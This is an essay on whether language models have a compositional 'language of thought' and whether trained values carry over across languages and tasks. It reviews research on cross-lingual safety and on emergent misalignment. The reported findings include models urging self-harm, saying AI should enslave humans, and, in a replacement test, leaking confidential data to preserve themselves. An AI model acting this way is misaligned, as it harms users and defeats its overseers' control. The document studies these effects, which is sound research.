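Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that any successful network must have implemented a classical architecture. Every success of a language model would then confirm their view. The reply is informative only if a network could succeed without implementing one, which depends on what counts as implementation.

Chalmers uses a standard definition, on which one algorithm implements another if it is a more fine-grained version with the same inputs and outputs. Millière and Buckner describe how to test for this by intervening. Researchers match states of the network to variables in the algorithm, then check whether changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. For example, an algorithm for (a + b) × c might first store the sum s = a + b and then multiply it by c. For (4 + 5) × 3, it stores 9 and returns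 27. If someone changes s to 10, it returns 30. A network that implements this algorithm should have a state that stands for s and has the same effect when changed. A network that adds 4 × 3 and 5 × 3 would give the same answers but have no state for the 9, so it would be implementing a different algorithm.

Real networks usually match a symbolic description only approximately. Millière and Buckner think an approximate description is still useful if it predicts how the network will behave in new cases. But if any rough resemblance counts, the implementation reply can't be false. Its defenders need to say in advance which symbols and rules they expect and how closely the network has to follow them.

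Inferences that depended on subject matter would count against the reply, since a classical rule applies to everything of the right form. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can develop a general circuit for syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when logic and belief conflict. This would not happen in a system that drew all its inferences by formal rules. People are similarly more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. A defender could say that in both cases the rules compete with associations, but would then be giving up the claim that the whole system is classical.

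Networks can also fail with new combinations. In a classical system, a symbol can fill any role open to its category, even one it has never filled. McCoy and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Linzen in which "hedgehog" appeared in the networks' training data only as the subject of a sentence. The networks often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop compositional representations only for the combinations in its training data.

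They illustrate this with an older system that stored one vector for each word, in which

king − man + woman ≈ queen

If "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. The pattern would result from having seen all four words, so it couldn't explain how the system would handle a new one. The tests on missing pairs are limited for a similar reason. The researchers withheld those pairs from the formula, but the networks could already have learned them, so a network could pass the test without having the ability to recombine that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain.

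A defender of the hypothesis would also have to show that the symbolic part of a network explains its important behaviour. Chalmers doubts this, arguing that combining symbols, separating them and drawing quasi-logical inferences are a tiny subset of what a network can do with its representations. He takes the success of deep learning as strong evidence that symbolic algorithms could not produce the same behaviour.

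One of McCoy and colleagues' results seems to point the other way. They trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from the states of language models at the final full stop. Its accuracy was 71% with real states from GPT-OSS and 96% with states calculated from their formula, even though it had learned only from real states. The real states therefore seem to contain a noisy version of a tidier structure. But the formula replaces only the representations, and the network still processes them in its usual way, so the result supports Chalmers's representational version and gives little evidence about computation. McCoy and colleagues leave for future work how networks build these structures and how later stages use them.

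McCoy and colleagues reject both the view that networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that networks fully implement them. They prefer Smolensky's "limitivism", the proposal that networks would become symbol systems in some limit but in practice only approximate them. As evidence, they point out that about 10% of their edits to GPT-OSS failed, but an imprecise formula would also cause failures. They also don't specify the limit, which might involve more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision or less noise. The proposal would be easier to test if it predicted, for example, that edits succeed more often in larger models. If the success rate stopped rising well short of 100%, and making the states perfectly symbolic harmed the model's performance, Chalmers's view would be more plausible.

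Piccinini argues that evidence about the brain bears on the language of thought hypothesis, though defenders of the classical version often treat it as relevant only to implementation. He reasons that hardware limits which architectures are possible, which in turn limits the possible representations and algorithms. He argues that neurons don't encode information digitally, which rules out Fodor's version for brains. He defends a nonclassical version in which some neural representations share part of the structure of natural language, but the brain processes them in a graded way that depends on much more than syntax.

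His argument about hardware doesn't transfer directly to language models, which run on digital chips. But the digits in those chips encode activations and weights, not John or loving, so the hardware doesn't make a model's thoughts classical either. To tell whether they are classical, one has to examine what the network does with its representations.

Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with a hidden compositional structure. They leave open whether this amounts to a classical architecture with a language of thought. There may be no single answer, because a network can match a classical algorithm closely in one task and poorly in another. The small transformer that learned to follow chains of variables comes close to a classical system, while Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 does not follow the classical procedure.

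### What each kind of code predicts

Comparing what different codes predict is a more useful test than asking whether a model's code resembles language. Structured vectors have roles and fillers, as a classical code does, but the roles and fillers can overlap, and the processing can be graded. An unstructured similarity space places each thought near others with similar meanings but doesn't record which part fills which role.

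| Finding | Classical code | Structured vectors | Unstructured similarity space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations have similar representations | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Researchers can swap an operation or its operand separately | Expected | Expected | Possible for short phrases |
| Moving a word to a new role changes what it applies to | Expected | Expected | Unexpected |
| Models usually retrieve the right pair, but less reliably from the middle of a list | Needs a limit on memory | Expected if roles overlap | Unexpected |
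| Claude adds by combining an estimate with an exact last digit | Needs several procedures | Possible | Explains only the estimate |
| Models recall some facts in only one direction or language | Needs a limit on recall | Needs a limit on recall | Needs a limit on recall |

The finding that led Anthropic to speak of a language of thought is in the first row, where all three codes make the same prediction. The last row doesn't distinguish between the codes either, because it concerns how models store and find facts more than how they represent them.

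Structured vectors fit the findings best overall, partly because a theory that allows any mixture of structure and blurring can accommodate almost any result. The theory's riskiest prediction is that vectors for known roles and fillers should also describe combinations left out of the fit. This held in most of McCoy and colleagues' tests but not for GPT-OSS in arithmetic, perhaps because the model relies more on memorised combinations there.

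### Which version each reading fits

The findings support the representational version of the hypothesis as a claim about language models. At least for short sentences and simple expressions, models have representations with parts that fill roles, and changing a part or its role usually has the expected effect. The multilingual features are evidence that the parts are abstract, but most of the evidence that the parts combine according to a grammar comes from experiments in one language.

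The findings are less favourable to the computational version of the hypothesis, which says that large models think by applying formal rules to symbols. Parallel heuristics, uneven retrieval and interference from beliefs all count against it, but they don't refute it for every task, since small networks can learn procedures that are very close to symbolic ones. The findings also weaken the argument that only a classical system could be systematic, but they don't show that human minds lack such a system.

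The findings are mostly irrelevant to one version of the hypothesis, Fodor's claim that people are born with such a code. They would be more relevant if a network developed similar structures from the amount and kind of experience a child has. Griffiths and colleagues call for experiments of this sort, and ask whether a network needs extensive practice with symbolic systems to become compositional or could learn to be compositional in a way more like a child does.

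## Why compositional concepts might, or might not, make values generalise

Companies train language models to have values such as honesty, but they can train and test the models on only a tiny fraction of the situations they will encounter. A trained value is reliable if it governs new cases for the same reason it governs the trained ones, and brittle if small changes to a case stop it from applying. The evidence for roles and fillers is some reason to hope that values will be reliable. If a model represents situations by recombining a limited stock of concepts, a value attached to one of those concepts might apply wherever the concept occurs.

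Suppose that a developer trains a model, entirely in English, not to deceive customers about prices. The developer also wants it to be honest with a patient who speaks Vietnamese. The argument that it will be has four steps:

1. The model represents deception in the same way in both situations.
2. Its evaluation of an action depends on whether the action is deceptive, not on cues that happened to accompany deception in training, such as talk of prices.
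3. Deceptiveness counts against an action in the same way whatever else is true of the action.
4. The evaluation determines what the model does.

This argument doesn't require a classical code. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (Queloz, 2025) cites Gareth Evans's view that thoughts have structure because thinkers use the same abilities in many of them. Someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy uses the same ability in both thoughts. For honesty to carry over from the shop to the hospital, a model only needs to use the same ability to recognise deception in both.

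Multilingual features are evidence mainly for the first step, and even that evidence has gaps, since Karne found that features can be less reliable in languages that are rare in the training data. Shared features are weak evidence of what an evaluation depends on, because a misleading cue can be multilingual too. For example, a model might have learned to avoid a pushy sales tone, which it could recognise in Vietnamese as easily as in English. Shared features also don't specify who is deceiving whom. A model that reacted to any mention of deception might refuse to help the victim of a fraud.

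### What separable concepts would save

A model judging 20 kinds of harmful act, done to 15 kinds of victim and described in 10 languages, would have to judge 20 × 15 × 10 = 3,000 cases. If the three factors contribute separately, it would have only 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 items to learn: how bad each act is, what difference each victim makes, and how each language describes the acts and victims.

Sharing concepts between languages provides only part of this saving. A model could convert every language into the same concepts and still need a separate judgement for each pairing of act and victim. It would then have to learn 310 items (300 pairings and 10 languages). The total falls to 45 only if the act and the victim contribute independently to the judgement, and multilingual features are no evidence that they do.

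Independent contributions would let the model work out cases it has never seen. Say that deceiving a customer scores 3 for wrongness, robbing a customer scores 5, and robbing an opponent at poker also scores 5. The two robberies suggest that it makes no difference whether the victim is a customer or an opponent. The score for deceiving an opponent should therefore be

3 + 5 − 5 = 3

But bluffing is part of poker, so the right score is 0. Because the act and the victim interact, no set of separate scores for acts and victims fits all four cases. The model can easily learn a single exception as a forty-sixth item. But it can't tell from the other cases where the exceptions are, so if any pairing might be one, it needs evidence about all 300.

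An exception can also distort other judgements, even when the training example is correct. If bluffing were the only training example with a poker opponent as the victim, the model might infer that having an opponent as the victim takes 3 points off any act. Robbing an opponent would then score 2 instead of 5. The model would misjudge the other 19 acts against opponents in all 10 languages, which is 190 cases.

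### Ability and inclination

Queloz notes that people who believe that humans walk dogs can also entertain the thought that dogs walk humans, though few believe it. Likewise, a model that can represent *deceiving patients is wrong* should be able to represent *deceiving patients is right*. Systematicity lets the model form both thoughts but doesn't make it more likely to accept either. A good grasp of deception doesn't make someone honest, since a con artist may understand it better than most honest people do. If Aizawa is correct, compositional representations don't guarantee even the ability to form both thoughts.

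A model could also evaluate an action correctly and not act on that evaluation. In a second paper, *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), Queloz distinguishes two questions a person can mean by "What should I do?" One is what the relevant considerations recommend. The other is what to do when one would much rather not follow that recommendation. Queloz is discussing people who take advice from AI, but the distinction also applies to a model's own behaviour. A model trained both to be honest and to complete sales might recognise that a claim is deceptive and make it anyway.

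This objection shows that compositional concepts are not enough, but inclinations can be systematic too. A classical machine infers P from any expression of the form P&Q. Similarly, a model could have one process that steers it away from any act it represents as deceptive, whoever the victim is. Training would have to produce that process, and Li and Webb's small networks learned general mechanisms only when their training was varied enough. If every deceptive act in the training data involved a price, training would do little to make the model separate deception from price.

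### Errors that spread

Recombination would extend a mistaken value as widely as a correct one. If a model learned from customer service that deception is acceptable when it keeps someone happy, it might deceive patients, voters and its own developers for the same reason. Something like this may occur in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations.

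Queloz discusses an extreme version of the problem for factual beliefs. Philosophers call it Burley's principle, after the medieval logician Walter Burley. Someone who believes that Paris is west of Prague can infer the weaker statement "Paris is west of Prague or whales are not mammals". If they later change their mind about Paris but keep the weaker statement, they have to conclude that whales are not mammals. The same reasoning could overturn any other truth.

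People rarely make this mistake, because P was their only reason for accepting "P or not Q", and they can give up both together. A system that stores conclusions without the reasons for them is at greater risk. If a model has learned many judgements that depended on one mistaken value, correcting that value might leave those judgements in place.

Errors that spread are at least easier to find. In the poker example, a test of 50 random cases would include at least one of the 190 misjudged cases about 96% of the time. If the model had learned all 3,000 cases separately and got only one wrong, the same test would find the mistake less than 2% of the time. But finding these errors requires testers who know the right answers and a test set that includes poker players.

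### Wholes that are worth more or less than their parts

The numerical example treated wrongness as a sum, which may be a poor model of value. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that a whole can be worth far more or far less than the sum of its parts. He called such wholes organic. His main example is the awareness of a beautiful object, which he thought has great value even though mere awareness has little, as does a beautiful object that nobody perceives.

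Malicious pleasure is a clearer case. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, explains that if suffering is bad and pleasure is good, simple addition implies that someone's suffering is less bad when another person enjoys it. With −10 for the suffering and +4 for the pleasure, the total is −6. Most people would say that the enjoyment makes things no better, and perhaps worse. Moore held that each part keeps its own value in any whole, so the difference has to come from the combination:

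value of the whole = −10 + 4 + value of the combination

The combination must be worth −4 or less for the whole to be at least as bad as the suffering alone. This is the same kind of interaction as the one between bluffing and poker.

Some philosophers doubt that organic unities exist. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* questions Moore's principle, and Heathwood describes two ways to maintain that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts in this case. One is to deny that pleasure in someone's suffering is good at all, as Kant might have, since he thought happiness good only in a person with a good will. The other is to hold that *being pleased* has no value until one specifies what the pleasure is about, so that the smallest item with a value is *being pleased by someone's suffering*.

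These replies may make the arithmetic work, but they don't help a learner much. If pleasure has a different value for each thing it can be about, a model has to learn all those values separately. Like the feature *John as agent of loving Mary*, these items are so specific that they can hardly be recombined.

Organic unities don't show that values lack all compositional structure, because addition is only the simplest way for parts to determine a whole. For example, the meaning of "not all of them passed" depends on its words and how they are arranged, but it isn't the sum of the words' meanings.

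### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism is a deeper challenge, because it denies that a part makes the same contribution in every case. On this view, the same consideration can count for one action, count against another and be irrelevant to a third. Dancy's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* include illegality, which is usually a reason against an act but can be a reason for it when someone wants to protest against the law. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow is considerate, but that doesn't make it a good thing to do. A promise normally gives someone a reason to act, but it may not if they had already promised not to keep their next three promises.

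If Dancy is right, a model can learn from experience with deception that deceptiveness may matter in a new case, but not that it must. Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and", which contributes differently to the meaning of "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". A competent speaker understands all three without applying a single core meaning.

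Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the parts that thoughts share to keep the same meaning in every context. If a moral consideration can count differently in different cases, as Dancy says, a network's sensitivity to context is an advantage. But a model's good judgement would then come more from wide experience than from recombining concepts, and it would be hard to predict how the model would judge a case unlike any in its training.

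Dancy's opponents, known as generalists, reply that considerations can depend on context and still follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a joke to show how context can affect a reason. If a remark is funny, that is normally a reason to make it. A receptive audience enables this reason, offensiveness can defeat it, and an overly sombre mood can make it stronger.

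If these conditions are few and regular, recombination becomes more useful. Suppose each of the 20 acts has three conditions that can cancel its wrongness, such as the victim having agreed to a game that involves bluffing. Each condition may be present or absent, so every case has eight versions, and the number of cases rises from 3,000 to 24,000. But the model has only 60 more items to learn, for a total of 105.

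The philosophers McKeever and Ridge argue that moral knowledge requires a finite number of considerations, enablers and defeaters that behave in regular ways, because otherwise people couldn't judge new cases reliably. One response is that moral wisdom is a skill that covers many situations but can fail in utterly new ones. In a model, such a skill would amount to brittle values, since developers most need reliability in situations they didn't foresee.

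A radical particularist might say that no finite formula describes how reasons combine. Selim Berker objects that this makes it unclear what it means for a consideration to "count in favour" of anything. If the radical view were true, no trained network could be right about every case, because a network is a finite formula. The same would presumably be true of a human brain.

Some considerations may always count the same way for or against an action, even if many do not. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) argues that Dancy's examples involve reasons that depend on more basic ones. Illegality, for instance, may matter only because of what a law protects. Crisp finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. Basic values like this would be better candidates for generalising by recombination than rules about promises or the law.

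Developers can also deliberately choose rules that ignore context. A model that must never help anyone make a nerve agent has to recognise such requests, but it doesn't have to weigh them against other considerations. However, absolute rules only work if they don't conflict. If a model must never deceive anyone and must always protect people from violence, a murderer who asks where a victim is hiding may force it to break one of the rules.

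### Queloz's harder challenge

In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Queloz separates four things that "the systematicity of thought" can mean:

- a pattern in people's abilities, such that those who can think one thought can think its recombinations
- the inner structure of a single thought, which consists of recombinable parts
- the degree to which a whole body of thoughts fits together
- the ideal of making one's thoughts fit together better

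Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerned abilities and the structure of single thoughts. Queloz thinks that networks have largely overcome it, and proposes a "hard systematicity challenge" based on the ideal. It is to build networks that strive for a body of thought that is consistent, coherent, comprehensive and based on a small number of principles. Recombinable concepts would help with each of these demands, but only up to a point:

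| Demand | What it means for values | What recombinable concepts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No contradictory judgements | Contradictions are easier to detect, but still possible |
| Coherence | Judgements support one another | Judgements can share premises, but the model has to make the inferences |
| Comprehensiveness | No important gaps | The model can represent new cases, but may evaluate them badly |
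| Principledness | General principles explain particular judgements | A principle can apply to anyone who fills a role |
| Parsimony | There are no more principles than necessary | A few principles suffice if considerations rarely interact |

The demands can also pull against each other. Adding an exception for poker makes a set of principles more comprehensive but less parsimonious.

Queloz uses "striving" to mean a robust tendency to produce judgements that fit together and to correct those that don't. Being able to represent a contradiction doesn't give a model any tendency to remove it. Queloz's evidence that models contradict themselves comes mostly from studies published between 2021 and 2025, so it is a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 meet the challenge.

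A model with this tendency might still struggle with values, because values may not fit together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome errors in their training data because all truths are connected. Queloz agrees that this can work for facts. For example, if a model learns that an *x* is in the middle row of a three-by-three grid, but not in the middle or right-hand square of that row, it could work out that the *x* is in the left-hand square without having read so.

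Value pluralists doubt that ethics allows many inferences like this. They hold that there are several basic values, that these can be incompatible, and that no common scale measures them all. If two factual beliefs conflict, at least one is false, but honesty and kindness can conflict even if both are genuine values. Someone who chooses one over the other may still feel regret or owe an apology. Training a model to remove every conflict between its values could therefore make them less accurate.

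A single value can still carry over to new cases if pluralism is true. Deception could count against an action in every language and profession even if nothing determined in advance how to weigh it against kindness. But pluralism undermines the single scale of wrongness in the numerical example, and with it the hope of calculating the right balance between values from a few trained cases.

Queloz describes a model called Kaleido that explicitly represents conflicts between values. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates 100 considerations, filters them and estimates whether each supports or opposes the action. But its training data came from GPT-4, so its relevance scores mostly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a consideration, and a value that often comes up in discussions of lying may not be important to this friend.

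Queloz thinks some models need more systematicity than others. When models help make decisions about people, those affected need to be able to check that like cases are treated alike. A model could meet this demand without fitting honesty and kindness into one harmonious system. But it would have to balance them the same way for the Vietnamese patient as for an English-speaking patient with the same illness and wishes.

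## Experiments on whether trained values carry over

Researchers have tested in two ways whether values carry over to new cases. Some train or measure a value in one language and test it in other languages. Others train a model on something narrow, such as bad advice about cars, and look for effects on unrelated subjects. Honesty learned in an English-speaking shop carries over to a Vietnamese patient only if the model represents deception the same way in both cases, bases its evaluation on the deception, gives it the same weight and acts on the result. Most experiments test only one or two of these conditions.

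### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Early studies found that training models in English to refuse malicious requests had limited effects in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) got a much better result with the simpler aim of making models write less toxic text. They used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which here makes the non-toxic continuation more probable and the toxic one less probable.

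They then tested the models on about 1,000 prompts designed to elicit toxic text in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. These are the chances that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged across the languages:

| Model | Before training | After training in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
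| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of their parameters. All the models also became slightly less fluent.

To explain the transfer, Li, Yong and Bach looked for the neurons responsible in mGPT. They trained a classifier on English comments to find a direction for toxicity, and picked the 100 neurons whose output was closest to it. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Several of the 36 promoted words on a single theme, such as corruption, in many languages, and toxic prompts in other languages activated them too. Training in English made them less active in every language. When the researchers suppressed the 36 neurons directly instead of training the model, the average toxicity score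 across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

This is good evidence that models share a representation of toxicity between languages and that training in one language can change how they act on it in others. It is weaker evidence of what the evaluation is based on, because toxicity depends largely on word choice. A model can write less toxic text by avoiding certain words, without keeping track of who is insulting whom. Such a model might also avoid quoting an insult even to condemn it. Deception is harder to recognise, since the same sentence can be honest from one speaker and deceptive from another.

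### Safety in widely and rarely written languages

To refuse harmful requests, a model has to judge what someone is asking for, so refusal is a harder test than toxicity. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) supports the view that models represent refusal similarly across languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found a small set of internal pathways that carry safe behaviour from languages with plenty of training text to languages with less.

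Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a very different result for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They measured how a model's internal state differs between harmful and harmless requests in English, and how much of this difference recurs in each of these languages. They report figures for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the English difference recurred. The exception was Llama in Swahili, with 27%.

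These figures describe representations. Oppong and colleagues did not analyse the models' replies, so the results don't show how often the models would refuse. The researchers suggest that the models understand harmful requests in these languages but don't connect them with their safety training. Their evidence is that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the same requests had nearly identical effects on the models' states, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. But the researchers subtracted the same average for harmless requests from both measurements, which makes them more similar, and both versions are in the same language. A model that understood little more than the general topic might also treat them alike. The models could therefore lack a shared concept of the harm, or they could have the concept but not base their evaluation on it.

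Some apparent safety failures are mostly due to a lack of ability. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), human raters scored medical answers in English and Hausa, with scores below zero for answers that were harmful on average. Five models that can run on local computers fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while a frontier model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. One of the smaller models often answered in Swahili, and a model that can't write Hausa will give poor medical advice in it whatever its values. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the smaller models put less weight on patients' safety in Hausa. The frontier model's small drop suggests that much of the gap disappears as models get better at a language, though the study included only one such model.

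Differences in safety between languages can also grow after a model's main safety training. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data in several languages has uneven effects on safety. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* gives some weak evidence for a remedy. In the small experiment it describes, done for a five-week course, safety training worked better when the model's written reasoning was in several languages than when all the training was in English.

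### Moral dilemmas in 107 languages

A model that refuses harmful requests in every language can still make different moral judgements in each. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models on 460 scenarios, machine-translated into 107 languages. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it has to hit one of two groups. The researchers measured six preferences, such as saving the young over the old or more lives over fewer, and compared them with about 40 million choices by people around the world.

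The models' judgements varied by language. Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to human preferences overall, always saved people over animals in most languages, but gave animals more weight in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino. For most models, the distance from human preferences was unrelated to a language's number of speakers. On a scale from 0 to about 2.45, Llama's distance was 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

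Jin and colleagues saw this as encouraging, since speakers of smaller languages did not get worse results. But equal distances don't show that a model has the same values in two languages. Suppose people save the young 70% of the time. A model that does so 50% of the time in one language and 90% in another is equally far from them in both, although its preferences in the two languages are very different. The number of people who speak a language is also only a rough guide to how much text in that language a model has learned from.

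Some of the variation was unrelated to language. When the researchers reworded scenarios in five ways for two Llama 3 models, at least four of the five versions got the same answer only 76% of the time. The study also can't show whether answers changed because a model represented the people in the scenario differently, responded to different features of the case or weighed the same features differently. Adapting to local opinion might be desirable, but a model that gives animals more weight in Georgian than in English probably doesn't do so because of local opinion.

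### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that much narrower training had a much wider effect. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to a later study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, these included statements that AI should enslave humans and encouragement to users to harm themselves. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. Most of the experts they surveyed before publication had not expected it.

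One of their controls tested whether the code itself was responsible. When users in the training data said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class, training on it did not make the model broadly misaligned. (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) builds on this control.) The flaws in the code therefore didn't cause the misalignment by themselves, and the model most likely learned from the apparent intention to harm someone who hadn't asked for them. The control tests what the model's evaluations are based on, and it shows that the original training changed something much more general than the researchers had specified.

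In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

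The effect can occur without examples of bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. The model became misaligned when they rewarded wrong answers.

The rates vary, but in some models misaligned answers are common. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of a model, each narrowly trained in one area. Each version answered 168 questions from outside those areas eight times. The version trained in medicine gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance version 34.5% and the sports version 27.3%. Most answers were still acceptable, so even this unusually wide generalisation was far from uniform.

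### Personas as the route

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after training on wrong answers, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm.

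Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. A character who deliberately gives bad advice about cars probably does other bad things too. Strengthening that character makes the wrong answers in the new training data more probable, so training strengthens the character, including its other behaviour. Some of the reasoning models mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

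Later studies support much of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified the relevant directions in a model before its narrow training, so they are more likely to be a cause of the misalignment than a by-product.

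Training a model to give bad advice about cars can also make it misaligned more generally. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model can learn to give bad advice only about cars, but training had to include a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. General misalignment fitted the training data better than the narrow kind and withstood disturbances better.

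Personas could also explain broad generalisation, in a different way from compositional concepts. A model could learn a single setting for how villainous its character is, rather than how bad each harmful act is. Changing that setting would affect every kind of act against every kind of victim, without the model learning anything about deception in particular. The model would still need its concepts to recognise opportunities to do harm, but its inclination to take them would depend on the character it was imitating.

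Training seems to strengthen a mixture of characters or traits that depends on the data, rather than change a single setting. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models, using 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways.

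### How stable the effect is

If misalignment spreads easily, good behaviour might too. Wang and colleagues further trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so its general behaviour had recovered more than its coding.

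Other results make this recovery look less impressive. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. Once they controlled for differences in the length of the training answers, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It gave almost no misaligned answers in the usual tests, but when the prompts resembled the original coding data, it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight test questions.

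Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training earlier. In their experiments on 12 open models, broad misalignment appeared late, after a model had nearly mastered the narrow task. With medical data, stopping early prevented the spread of untruthful behaviour in 67% of cases. Larger models were more strongly affected. Many teams have now reproduced emergent misalignment, so it is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the model, the data and the length of training.

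### Emergent misalignment in other languages

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* combines the two experimental designs. The researchers trained Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text and tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The misalignment spread to every language, though unevenly. The models seemed to have a shared internal direction for misalignment, and the misalignment was strongest in languages whose representations overlapped most with that direction.

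If this result holds for larger models, shared representations carry bad inclinations between languages as well as good ones. A developer who checked the model only in Portuguese would probably notice a problem that began in English, but one who checked only in a language that shares less of its representations with English might miss it. The result is a correlation in one family of small models, so it doesn't prove that overlap causes the spread. A model that writes poor Yoruba may also seem less malicious in that language because its answers are less coherent.

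### Principles and examples

Developers mostly want good values to carry over to new situations, but a set of good examples often fits more than one value. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured more pro-American positions on political questions.

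The examples were identical, so the explanations must have determined what the models generalised from. This is the most direct evidence that developers can influence what a trained evaluation is based on. It also shows that the examples alone did little to determine that basis.

Li, Wichers and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information. They first trained models on documents that explained why a model should not protect itself in this way, and then on ordinary conversations that followed the same principles. These are the rates of harmful behaviour:

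| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that included written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents may help less as the number of examples grows. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, but by then both rates were too close to zero for the test to show a difference.

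The researchers compared a list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions generalised better than the short list. The explanations were better than the detailed rules at preventing a model from reinterpreting a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the short list, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

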